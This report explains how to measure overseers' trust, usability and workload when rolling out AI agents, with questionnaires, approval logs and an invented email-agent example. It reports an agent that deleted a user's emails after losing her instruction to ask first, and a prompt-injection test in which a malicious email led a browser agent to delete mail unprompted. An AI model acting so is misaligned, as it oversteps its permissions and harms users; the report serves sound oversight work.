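# Measuring the trust and usability experience of people who oversee AI agents, and using it in staged rollout decisions

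## Staged rollouts, overseers and what trust means here

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, filling in web forms or sending email on someone's behalf. Developers often release agents in a staged rollout, giving the system to a small group first and to larger groups later. A gate is the point between two stages when someone must choose to expand the release, hold it, narrow it or withdraw the agent. By the first gate, the first group has spent days or weeks approving, watching and correcting the agent's work. These people, whether ordinary users or appointed supervisors, are the agent's overseers. Their experience is evidence for the decision, but people can be very happy with an unreliable agent, so the value of that evidence depends largely on whether their trust matches the agent's reliability.

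### How a rollout widens

A developer can widen a release by giving the agent to more people or by letting it do more without asking. The first usually starts with the developer's own staff, then moves to invited testers, an opt-in preview, a small share of all users, and finally everyone. Staff know the product and can talk directly to the engineers when it breaks. Invited testers are outsiders chosen by the developer. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a browser agent in August 2025, called for testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and had no safety-critical set-ups. A randomly drawn share of all users is the first stage that reaches people who never volunteered.

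The rollout of that browser agent moved in both directions. Anthropic's staff first used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings and draft email replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the company then opened the agent to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan on August 26, 10,000 on September 16, the rest of the waitlist on September 29, all Max subscribers on November 24 and all paying subscribers on December 18. On November 24 it also added a feature that lets a user approve a plan once and have the agent carry it all out without further requests. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the agent would act without approval whenever an automatic check classified the action as safe. Every paid plan already had the beta, so this step mainly gave the agent more freedom. The agent still asks before certain irreversible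 or costly actions, such as a purchase, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

Adding users and giving the agent more freedom on the same day, as happened on November 24, makes the evidence harder to interpret. If users start interrupting the agent more often the week after, the cause may be the new users or the agent's added freedom.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe the second direction as four stages. The agent first only advises, then shares the work, then acts alone within narrow limits under human review. In the last stage, people govern it through policy and audits. They want evidence of safety and predictability before each step, and would reduce human involvement only after measured improvement. They argue by analogy with driver-assistance systems and don't report an experiment with agents.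 They also hope that autonomy and trust will grow together, which is sensible as long as trust follows the evidence and teams don't treat growing trust as evidence of safety.

### An email agent

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has built an email and calendar agent, and 200 of its employees use it. The company plans to release it next to 2,000 invited testers, and then to 5% of subscribers. For now, the agent drafts messages without asking but asks before it sends or deletes anything. A bad draft takes a minute to edit, but the company can't take back a message sent to the wrong client.

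The team must decide whether to give 2,000 outsiders the agent and, separately, whether to give anyone auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking before each action. It could well decide to release the agent without auto-approve, or to allow auto-approve only for sending calendar invitations.

### What overseers do, and what traces it leaves

*Oversight* covers several kinds of work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails or before it does something risky. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework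 (ARC)* (2026) applies the same five levels to agents that companies build for their own use, and calls for stricter governance as the person's role shrinks.

For a rollout team, the useful distinction between overseers is when they step in, because that determines what records they leave. An overseer who approves each action beforehand leaves a list of requests, each with a yes or no and a response time. The list does not show whether she read the requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* identifies preventing disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver's role.

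An overseer who watches an agent and interrupts it leaves a record of stops and takeovers, each with a time and often a correction. An hour without an interruption is harder to interpret, because the agent may have worked well or the overseer may have been away.

A reviewer who checks the finished result leaves edits, reversals and complaints. The team learns more about quality from these, because the reviewer has seen the outcome, but they come after the action. The reviewer can fix a draft, and perhaps undo a deletion if the mail system keeps a copy, but cannot recall a message that the client has read.

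Most people mix these roles, and products allow it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets the agent read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. Users also change roles over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of a coding agent tend to approve each step, while experienced users tend to let it run and interrupt it. Approving a whole plan also changes the record, because one click then covers dozens of actions, so a fall in the number of approvals after such a change doesn't measure changes in attention.

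### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or acting on its output. In this account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

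Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. An operator, for example, may not have time to switch it on. Circumstances can also lead people to rely on automation they don't fully trust, as when an employee with ninety unread messages approves a reply she has doubts about. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also distinguish trust from reliance for language models. They point out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do, so reliance does not increase in proportion to trust.

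A competing definition of trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. The difference affects how users answer a team's questions. The same employee can give different answers to "Do you expect the agent to write the right reply?" and "Would you let it send replies without asking?", because the second answer also depends on how much a wrong reply would harm her.

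An agent's trustworthiness is how reliably it does the task. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and comfortably people can do their task with the system, and an overseer's task includes finding out what the agent did and stopping it. Usability can distort trust. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a system more, though neither has an obvious link to what the system can do. A redesigned approval screen could raise the email agent's trust ratings even if the agent kept making the same mistakes.

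Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the email agent's deletions improve from 90% correct to 99% and the employees' trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether people trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. Suppose the agent gets 98% of drafts and 90% of deletions right, and an employee expects 94% of everything to be right. Her trust is correct on average, but she overtrusts the agent with deletions, the one action that can lose her mail, and checks drafts more than she needs to.

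Trust in an agent can also be justified in one setting but not in another. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, as Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). She came to trust it on small tasks there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When she connected her real inbox, the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting her mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman puts it at the entire inbox.

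This is one person's account of one failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. But her trust may have been quite accurate for the test inbox. The email agent's team would likewise be generalizing from one setting to another if it took the ratings of 200 employees, who all use the company's own mail system, as a forecast for 2,000 outsiders. The phone matters as well, because a stop control that works only at the desk is a usability fault that no one notices until they need to stop the agent from somewhere else.

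### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

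Disuse deprives a rollout of evidence, even though it can seem like a safe failure. An employee who rewrites every draft and refuses every deletion does more work than before, and the team learns little about the agent because it rarely acts. If the team then holds the release because such users are uneasy, people whom a reliable agent would have helped don't get it. Goldman quotes Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI operations consultancy, as saying that most clients either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why their work has grown.

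Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they happen because designers forget how rare the real event is. Permission requests work much like alarms. If one request in 200 concerns a harmful action, the other 199 interrupt the employee unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. An employee who approves requests without reading them is neglecting the safeguard (disuse) and over-relying on the agent (misuse).

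Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A team that turns on auto-approve for an agent and tells employees to keep an eye on it comes close to abuse in this sense.

A team cannot conclude from a high trust score that overseers are careless or misusing the automation. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman with automation of constant reliability. Participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what the machine can do, but they present this as a guess that needs testing. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust", and the same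 advice applies to whoever sets the target for a gate.

### What overseers can tell, and what only tests of the agent can

The email agent's team can collect three kinds of evidence from its 200 employees. Questionnaires and interviews provide evidence about trust and usability. Logs of approvals, interruptions and corrections show reliance, which is what employees do when they oversee the agent. To test what employees catch, the team plants known mistakes in the agent's work, called seeded errors, and counts how many get past them. The share of wrong or harmful actions that overseers let through is their miss rate. Seeded errors can help the team distinguish a good agent with attentive overseers from a mediocre agent whose overseers have stopped reading its requests, since in either case employees might approve 97% of requests and rate the agent highly.

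The miss rate measures how well people catch errors, not how often the agent makes them. If *h* is the share of proposed actions that are harmful and *m* is the miss rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful and still go through is *h* × *m*. If employees miss 10% of seeded errors, an agent that proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 times does damage once in 10,000 actions. An agent that proposes one once in 50 times does damage once in 500 actions, twenty times as often. This calculation assumes that people miss real errors as often as seeded ones, so it may underestimate the damage when real errors are well hidden. For any action that auto-approve covers, no person can refuse it, so *m* is 1 unless an automatic check steps in. The wider the agent's permissions, the more the safety case depends on *h*, which only tests of the agent can establish.

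Deliberate attacks show the gap clearly, because the user may never see them. Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases in which text from outsiders was meant to hijack the agent. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded, and with them 11.2% did. In one successful attack, the agent read a malicious email claiming that messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and it deleted the user's mail without asking. Staff who enjoyed having their calendars managed would have had no reason to report this weakness. When Anthropic later let the agent act without approval, it cited newer attack tests. With all safeguards running, it recorded no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model and a 0.3% success rate on Fable 5. These are the developer's own figures, for attacks its testers had thought of. Anthropic had wanted the pilot's 1,000 users to expose the agent to requests, websites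 and malicious content that internal testing could not reproduce.

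## Questionnaires for trust, usability and workload

Trust is an attitude, so the email agent's team has to ask people about it. Researchers usually give people several statements, called items, about the same attitude and average the answers, because people can misread any single item.

To validate a questionnaire, researchers collect evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. They check that the items agree with each other, often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which comes close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. They use factor analysis to test whether the items measure one thing or several. They also check that scores change when they should, for example that people report less trust in a system that makes more mistakes. Even if a questionnaire passes these checks, its scores may not show how much trust an agent deserves.

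### The Jian scale: trust and distrust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 items, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are about trust, such as "The system is dependable". The last is "I am familiar with the system", which an employee could rate 7 even if she distrusts the agent.

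The original evidence for the scale was thin. The scale meets six of the 13 points on the checklist used by George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales. The 2000 paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues had people rate single words and then turned the words into statements. The database's reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements.

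Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) later did this work in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed 1,485 people two recorded videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81 respectively. The scale clearly picks up a large difference in quality, at least among people who watch a system without using it.

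Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70, and a two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model. They therefore recommend averaging items 1 to 5 as a distrust score and items 6 to 12 as a trust score, and never combining the two scores.

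A combined score can hide the difference between people who have no opinion of an agent and people who both trust and distrust it. Suppose that employees who got the email agent yesterday average 2 on trust and 2 on distrust because they have no opinion yet. Employees who have used it for a month average 4.5 on trust and 5.5 on distrust because they like its drafts but fear its deletions. If the team reverses the distrust items and averages all 12, both groups score about 3.7. The first group needs more time with the agent, but the team should investigate why the second group fears deletions.

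McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they still accept one overall score, because answers to the 12 items were so consistent with each other (alpha of 0.94). Both groups concede that the split may partly come from the wording, since people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones. The two-factor model of Scharowski and colleagues also missed one of their own criteria for a good fit. A rollout team doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, because it loses nothing by reporting two averages and can combine them later.

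Trust scores are most useful when the team compares them with earlier scores from the same questionnaire. A pass mark such as "average trust above 5" is harder to defend, because Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original Jian scale skews towards positive ratings. Changing questionnaires during a rollout can make scores hard to compare, because two trust questionnaires can measure different things, as *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) argues about the Jian scale and a rival. The Jian scale has twelve items, which is a lot to ask every week, so it suits the end of a stage, especially if the team wants to know about suspicion as well as confidence.

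### TOAST: understanding and performance

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. It has nine items, each rated on a seven-point scale. Four cover the user's understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five cover the system's performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Its developers found the same two factors in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and both scores predicted answers on related questionnaires.

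TOAST is attractive for surveying overseers because it includes items on understanding. An employee who doesn't know which actions the agent takes without asking can't supervise it well, however good its drafts are. But these items record only how well employees believe they understand the agent, and even confident employees can be wrong.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested whether TOAST scores are related to people's actual choices. Its 294 online participants sorted bullets from empty casings, either by hand or with an automated helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. In the first round, participants could overrule the helper on each object. Trust fell during that round among people with the 60% helper and stayed about the same among those with the 90% helper, as it should.

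In the second round, participants had to either hand over four objects at a time or sort all four themselves, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 point to 100. People were somewhat more likely to sort by hand when the penalty was high. TOAST scores did not correlate with how strongly a person reacted to the penalty (r = −0.03). This is limited evidence against TOAST, because a person who always uses the helper and a person who never does both show no reaction to the penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether TOAST predicts how much people rely on a system overall.

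Trust in both helpers also fell by similar amounts in the second round, although neither had become less accurate. Porter and Fealing can't say whether the penalties or the loss of case-by-case control caused this. Trust could fall in the same way when a developer moves users from approving each action to approving a whole plan, and the team might then mistake a reaction to the new approval method for a sign that the agent had got worse.

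### The S-TIAS, for frequent use

The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) is a three-item version of the Jian scale that McGrath and colleagues made so that researchers could measure trust repeatedly without interrupting people for long. The items cover the person's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. People rate each item from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

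They chose the items from two studies of 270 people each, keeping those that agreed best with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to use the system. They then ran two more studies, with 182 and 180 people, who read about a virtual assistant and filled in either the long scale or the short one. In the first, the assistant was described as performing well to some participants and badly to others. In the second, the descriptions differed in the assistant's integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in the user's interest. The short scale detected both differences, even though none of its items mentions integrity. It also predicted people's intention to follow the assistant's recommendations about as well as the long scale did.

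The participants read descriptions and said what they intended to do, so these studies don't show what a score of 6 means for someone approving real deletions. Answers to the three items are also almost perfectly consistent (alpha of 0.97), which suggests that the items are nearly redundant. That is acceptable for a quick reading after a week's work. But the S-TIAS has no distrust item, so a team that uses it alone can't distinguish users who have become suspicious from users who have no opinion yet.

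### Usability: SUS and UMUX-Lite

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986, and it has been the standard short usability questionnaire for decades. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. To score the sheet, the team subtracts 1 from the answer to each odd-numbered statement, subtracts the answer to each even-numbered statement from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies the sum by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100.

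Here is how one employee might rate the email agent:

| Item, in short | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
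| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 32, so the score is 80. The score is useful mainly for comparison and is not a percentage. The average across several hundred published usability studies is about 68. Researchers have found that SUS gives consistent results and separates systems people find easy from systems they struggle with, even in fairly small samples. A team could use it once per rollout stage, or before and after redesigning the approval screen.

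UMUX-Lite, which Lewis, Utesch and Maher introduced in 2013, has two items, "This system's capabilities meet my requirements" and "This system is easy to use". People answer each from 1 to 7. The team subtracts 1 from each answer, adds the results and multiplies by 100/12, so answers of 6 and 5 give (5 + 4) × 100/12 = 75. Lewis, Utesch and Maher found that the scores track SUS closely and published a formula for estimating a SUS score from them (0.65 times the UMUX-Lite score, plus 22.9). In this example, the estimate is about 72. A team should decide at the start which of the two numbers to report, because a switch from 75 to 72 would look like a small decline. UMUX-Lite suits a survey that people see often, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

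### Workload: NASA-TLX

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Hart and Staveland published in 1988, measures how demanding people found a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a line from 0 to 100. The performance line runs from perfect to failure, so a higher rating means a heavier load on all six lines. In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of these dimensions and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times a person chooses a dimension becomes its weight in the average. Many researchers skip this step and take an unweighted average.

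An employee who spends an hour answering the agent's requests might rate mental demand 60, physical demand 5, time pressure 70, performance 25, effort 50 and frustration 60. The plain average is 45. A team might reasonably drop physical demand because the work is at a desk, but that raises the average to 53. The same hour then seems harder, and the team can't compare the result with studies that used all six ratings.

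The separate NASA-TLX ratings are usually more informative than their average. High time pressure with low mental demand suggests that requests arrive faster than people can read them, while high mental demand suggests that each request is hard to judge. The questionnaire works best right after a defined piece of work, while people still remember it.

### What these scales miss about supervision

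SUS and NASA-TLX come from settings where a person operates a machine to get something done. An overseer also has to notice mistakes, and a product can become more pleasant to use as that part of the job disappears. If the email agent's team removed the approval request for deletions, employees would probably find the agent less cumbersome and their work less demanding, so SUS scores would rise and NASA-TLX scores would fall. Employees would also start to lose mail, because they could no longer reject mistaken deletions.

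Low workload is ambiguous for the same reason. An employee may report little effort because the requests are clear or because she approves them unread. The performance question is also hard for an overseer to answer, since it is about her own performance and she may well rate the agent's instead. Neither questionnaire covers whether people could tell what the agent had done, stop it in time or undo its work. Summer Yue could have given OpenClaw excellent usability ratings until the day she needed to stop it from her phone.

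Trust and usability ratings also tend to rise and fall together. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.74 and 0.73 between them for the two interfaces it compared. A team that finds both ratings high therefore has weaker evidence in the system's favor than two independent measures would provide.

### Why changing the wording matters

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines modified versions of the Jian scale, warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undo its validity. This applies to edits a team might make to fix these gaps, such as replacing "the system" with "the agent's deletions", dropping an item that seems insulting, or shortening the scale to five points. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that validated trust questionnaires are modified in more than half of the publications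 that use them, and say that researchers rarely check the altered version.

The reason is that a questionnaire is validated with particular wording. When researchers show that 12 statements form two factors, the result applies to those statements, in that order, with those answer options and that kind of respondent. Changing a noun can bring different examples to mind. An employee who reads "the system" may think of the agent together with the approval screen and the undo button, but "the AI" may make her think only of the language model. Dropping an item changes the average even if nobody's attitude has changed, as the NASA-TLX example showed.

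Some changes are hard to avoid, and researchers make them too. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI", but they then tested the reworded questionnaire on 1,485 people. Martin-Boyle and colleagues edited a trust scale for explainable AI so that people would rate the language model and not the whole interface. They also left out a reverse-scored item because earlier research had found the scale more consistent without it. The email agent's team can't run a validation study for each edit, but it can leave the standard items alone and explain in the introduction that "the AI assistant" means the email agent. It can then put its own questions in a separate block and treat the answers as evidence from unvalidated questions. If it does change an item, it should start a new series of scores and not compare them with the old ones.

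### When trust falls and behaviour doesn't

Even a well-validated trust score can mislead a team about what people do. PaperTrail is an interface that breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and marks the ones that the source papers don't support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether seeing the unsupported claims would make people more careful. They had 26 NASA researchers and engineers edit two drafts written by a language model, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to sources.

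Participants reported less trust in the model when they used PaperTrail. Their average rating was 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft participants kept, where 1 means that they changed nothing. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference well within chance. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, so it would have looked worse on a usability survey even though it made people more sceptical.

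Participants' comments suggest that time pressure was why so little changed. They had about 20 minutes per task on a slow system, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One said they had relied on the AI more because of it. Employees with a full inbox face similar pressure, so they may keep approving requests at the same speed even if they become more sceptical.

The study had only 26 participants, too few to rule out a modest change in behaviour. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for rushing, typing gibberish or being held up by the slow system. Another weakness is that the measure of reliance counts edits regardless of whether they fixed anything. One participant questioned the model to check its accuracy but didn't change the text, which would count as full reliance.

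With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. Both figures are rough because the sample was so small, but teams that redesign an agent between stages have reason to doubt that a link between trust and behaviour in one version will hold in the next.

### Can simulated users answer instead?

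Surveys take people's time, so a team that changes its agent every week might want a language model to play the user. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this against an earlier study of 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. The study covered five subject areas and three levels of certainty, which gives 15 reliance rates to compare.

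The simulated users relied on the AI at very different rates from people. Wang and Hu asked four models to choose between two options, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first. The closest model differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time and this model 43%. In a separate test with sampled answers, one small model never relied on the AI, and another nearly always did when the AI sounded confident.

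A team might ask only which version of an agent people would rely on more, and the models did somewhat better at this. One with 72 billion parameters put the 15 conditions in nearly the right order, mostly because it relied more on confident answers. But for differences between subjects, the best of the four models had an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Telling the models to play different kinds of people didn't reliably help. It brought one model's overall rates closer to the human ones but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

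Wang and Hu tested no frontier model and had only published averages from one human study, so newer models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a team has no good reason to use simulated answers in a rollout decision. The task, a single answer to a trivia-style question, was also simpler than oversight. An employee's reliance on the email agent also depends on her workload, her last bad experience and how many requests she has already answered that day.

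### A short survey for the email agent

The email agent's team could ask its 200 employees the 11 questions below. The first six are standard items with their wording unchanged, so a short introduction explains that "the AI assistant" and "the system" both mean the email agent. The team would decide separately how often to send the survey and to how many people.

| Question | Answer | Why the team asks it |
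|---|---|---|
| 1. I am confident in the AI assistant. | 1–7 | S-TIAS. Together with 2 and 3, it shows how trust changes from week to week. |
| 2. The AI assistant is reliable. | 1–7 | S-TIAS. It is the closest of the three to a judgement of performance. |
| 3. I can trust the AI assistant. | 1–7 | S-TIAS. The validated score is the average of all three, so the team can't drop it. |
| 4. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output. | 1–7, with room to explain | Jian scale. The S-TIAS doesn't cover distrust, and the explanation may point to a fault. |
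| 5. This system's capabilities meet my requirements. | 1–7 | UMUX-Lite. A low answer warns of people who will stop using the agent. |
| 6. This system is easy to use. | 1–7 | UMUX-Lite. It completes the usability score. |
| 7. Of the next 100 drafts the agent writes, how many will be right? | 0–100 | The team can compare the answer with the agent's measured accuracy on drafts. |
| 8. Of the next 100 deletions it proposes, how many will be right? | 0–100 | The same comparison for the riskier action. |
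| 9. Which can the agent do without asking you: draft, send, delete? | Tick all that apply | It tests understanding, which TOAST only asks people to rate. |
| 10. The last time the agent started something you didn't want, what happened? | Stopped it; undid it; found out too late; hasn't happened | The usability scales don't ask about stopping or undoing. |
| 11. How rushed did you feel when you checked its requests? | 0–100 | It adapts the time-pressure rating from NASA-TLX, because hurried people may approve what they doubt. |

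Questions 7 and 8 are the most useful for checking whether trust is calibrated. The team can compare an expected number of correct deletions with the agent's test results, but it can't do that with an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The employee from the previous section expects 94% of everything to be right. Her S-TIAS score doesn't reveal her mistake, but these two answers would show that she is four percentage points too pessimistic about drafts and four too optimistic about deletions. The comparison only works if the survey and the tests use the same definition of "right", so the team should include it on the form. Many people are also bad at estimating percentages, so the team should pay more attention to a gap that most employees share than to any one person's number.

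Question 9 has a correct answer, and the team has to update the answer key whenever the agent's permissions change. At this stage, drafting is the only thing the agent can do without asking. An employee who thinks it can also delete without asking may be looking for a danger that the product already blocks. Once auto-approve is on in a later release, an employee who thinks the agent still has to ask before deleting may miss a real deletion.

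An answer of "found out too late" to question 10 needs a follow-up even if only one employee picks it, because the team can look for the incident in the logs and check whether others had the same problem without noticing. An average would hide that answer. The team should also not add all 11 answers into one score, because a rise in ease of use could cancel out a rise in suspicion.

The survey leaves out a question product teams may want to ask: whether employees would like the agent to stop asking for approval. The answers would help the team estimate demand for auto-approve, but an employee who is tired of permission requests has a reason to say yes even if the agent isn't ready.

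## What approval, interruption and takeover logs show

The email agent's logs record what employees do as it happens, while a survey relies on employees to remember and report it. Logs also take none of the employees' time and cover people who never answer surveys. But almost every figure a team can calculate from the logs has both a reassuring explanation and a worrying one.

### Eight signals and what a rise can mean

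Most of these signals are ratios of two counts, so a change in either count can change them. In the table below, a session is one continuous conversation with the agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Signal | How the team calculates it | Reassuring explanation of a rise | Worrying explanation of a rise |
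|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Requests granted ÷ requests answered | The agent proposes better actions | Employees have stopped reading requests |
| Time to decide | Median seconds between a request and its answer | Employees read more carefully | Requests have become harder to understand |
| Auto-approve share | Sessions with auto-approve on ÷ all sessions | Employees have seen the agent work reliably | Employees are tired of requests |
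| Interruption rate | Turns that the user stops ÷ all turns | Employees watch more closely | The agent goes wrong more often |
| Takeover rate | Tasks that a person finishes by hand ÷ tasks the agent starts | Employees spot trouble earlier | The agent gets stuck more often |
| Edit rate | Drafts changed before sending ÷ drafts sent | Employees read drafts more closely | Drafts have got worse |
| Undo rate | Actions reversed ÷ reversible actions taken | Employees find and repair more mistakes | More mistakes get past approval |
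| Abandonment rate | Tasks dropped without a result ÷ tasks started | Employees try the agent on harder work | The agent fails at work it used to manage |

Short decision times are more informative than long ones. An employee can't read a 300-word email in two seconds, so a two-second approval is good evidence that she didn't read it, unless she had already seen the draft. A ninety-second approval is harder to interpret, because she may have read the email twice or stopped to answer the phone.

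A rate can change because the mix of requests changes, even if nobody's behaviour does. Suppose that one month employees approve 99% of 900 requests to send and 79% of 100 requests to delete. The overall approval rate is 97%. If the next month brings 950 requests to send and 50 to delete, and employees approve the same share of each kind, the overall rate rises to 98%. The team can avoid this problem by reporting each kind of action separately.

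*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be true, but a plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command, and rejecting one can be a way to ask for a revision.

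An approval rate also leaves out actions the agent no longer has to ask about. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These rules remove routine requests that people would have granted, which lowers the approval rate for the remaining requests. The rate excludes users who switch off the checks completely, although they may be the people who trust the agent most.

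### Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents

The email agent has no auto-approve yet, so its team needs evidence from elsewhere on how people use the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions across Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only individual tool calls, such as one edit to a file. They sampled 998,481 of these calls.

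To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude read the records and label them, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. The system grouped similar records and dropped any group with too few tool calls or customers. The researchers checked the labels against internal data where possible, but they couldn't read the customers' records to see whether Claude had labelled them correctly.

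Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The Decoder put less weight on this rise, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let the agent run without interruption in about 91% of turns.

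Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% came from people who already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Interruptions in this last group don't mean the agent did anything wrong, so a team that counts every stop as an error will underrate it.

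On the API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People were therefore least involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none.

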